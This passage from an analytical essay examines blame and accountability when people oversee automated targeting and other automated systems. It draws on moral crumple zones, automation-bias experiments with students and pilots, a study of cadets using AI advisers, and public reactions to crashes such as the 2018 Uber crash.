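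The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Some mentioned only much later in the story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

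Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which an operator was visibly at the controls. By contrast, when a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became public.

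Her cases show how blame can fall on operators, but not how often it does, since she chose them to illustrate the idea. The operators in both accidents also made real mistakes. Whether they were wrongly blamed depends on how much control they had, which is the difficult question. The air defence record fits the idea only loosely, because the military punished almost nobody. The closest example of a crumple zone is the tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 case, who faced a possible reprimand. After Minab, officials attributed the mistake to human error rather than new technology, which protects the technology, but they did not publicly blame a particular person.

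The hurried approver fits the description of a moral crumple zone well, because the log records his name but not that of the person who gave him only twenty seconds. If the supervisor clearly sees a light aircraft, has forty seconds left to intervene and does nothing, she deserves the blame and is not a crumple zone. If her commander instead gives her six screens to watch and she misses the aircraft on the fourth, her position is much like the approver's. A crumple zone arises when people are blamed for more than they could control, which can happen under either form of oversight.

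*Who is controlling whom?* (2023), a study of AI in security decisions, warns that people who keep the final decision could become "moral scapegoats" for the machine's mistakes. It suggests reversing the roles, so that a person acts and the AI checks. In targeting, an officer would choose a truck to attack, and the software would raise an alert if it detected a child nearby. This would tie the decision more closely to someone who can answer for it. However, the software would no longer find targets, which is the main reason armies buy it, and officers who relied on its alerts would be prone to errors of omission, missing dangers it did not flag.

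### Does being answerable make people check?

Blaming approvers might be useful even when it is somewhat unfair, if the prospect of blame makes them more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who also measured how often students missed events that a monitoring aid failed to announce, tested this in an experiment published in 2000. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission.

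Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. In a later analysis, the researchers found that the pilots' own sense of accountability mattered, regardless of what they had been told. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern in students and commercial pilots. Those who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

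The pilots may already have felt accountable, as most people responsible for passengers would, so that one more instruction changed little. The link with felt accountability is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments. If so, making a careless pilot feel accountable would not necessarily help. The two accounts of professional pilots may describe the same flights, so they should not count as separate confirmation.

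The pilot result is probably more relevant to officers who approve strikes than the more hopeful student result, because officers are trained professionals who already know that lives depend on them. A warning that someone will investigate bad strikes may therefore achieve little. Holding officers accountable for how they check recommendations, for instance by reviewing a random sample of their approvals every week, is closer to the kind of accountability that was associated with fewer errors. Such reviews also do not have to wait for a strike to go wrong.

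### Felt responsibility in a simulated attack

Software may also weaken the sense of responsibility that seems to go with careful checking. Salatino and colleagues tested this in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). Cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They completed one block of trials without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. Only some trials posed a moral conflict.

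The AI influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI than when they worked alone. The result for the conservative AI suggests that even a cautious adviser can make people feel that a decision is less their own.

The researchers also indirectly measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing something oneself. Psychologists usually do this by having people estimate the time between their action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter when people feel that they caused the effect. The cadets' sense of agency rose in the morally difficult trials. This does not contradict the drop in reported responsibility, which was linked to the presence of an AI and not to the difficulty of the decision. A person can also feel strongly that they caused something while thinking that someone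 else shares the blame.

The cadets decided whether to attack, so the experiment is closer to approval than to veto. It does not show how responsible a supervisor feels after letting a countdown run out. The supervisor might feel even less responsible than the cadets did, or might feel worse than someone who approved a strike and moved on to the next, having watched the whole countdown and been able to stop it.

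Feeling less responsible does not make a cadet less responsible. He had the same power to hold fire with the AI as without it, and if its advice was poor, he had the same reason to reject it. His feeling could be a fair judgement that the people who built the adviser share the blame, or it could be an excuse, and researchers cannot tell which from a questionnaire. People also feel guilty about accidents they could not have prevented. Felt responsibility is more useful as a warning about future behaviour than as a measure of actual responsibility. If officers feel that the software has made the decision, they may check less, and fewer will understand their own position well enough to meet the tracing condition.

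### Whom the public blames

Public blame is a poor measure of who was at fault, because it depends on what people know at the time. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel, much like a supervisor with a veto. Elish describes how video of the driver looking down spread within days, and how the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, a preliminary federal report described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and how automatic braking had been switched off. The report gave the public much more reason to blame the company, although the driver's share of the fault had not changed.

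Research on how people judge machines offers little to generalise from. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* notes that earlier studies reached no consistent conclusion about how people judge AI's behaviour and decisions, and the paper itself concerns dilemmas in general rather than attacks. To isolate the effect of the form of control, researchers would have to describe the same fatal strike to three groups, changing only whether an officer approved it, failed to veto it or was absent. They would also have to vary how much the officer could have known. If people blamed an officer who approved the strike in a hurry as heavily as one who had spent an hour with the evidence, that would suggest a crumple zone. Heavy blame for the approver would not be enough by itself to suggest one, because some approvers deserve it.

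People tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, so they might blame an officer who let the countdown run out less than one who pressed "approve". This might be true even if the first officer had a full minute and a clear view of the flour sacks, while the second had twenty seconds and a rating.
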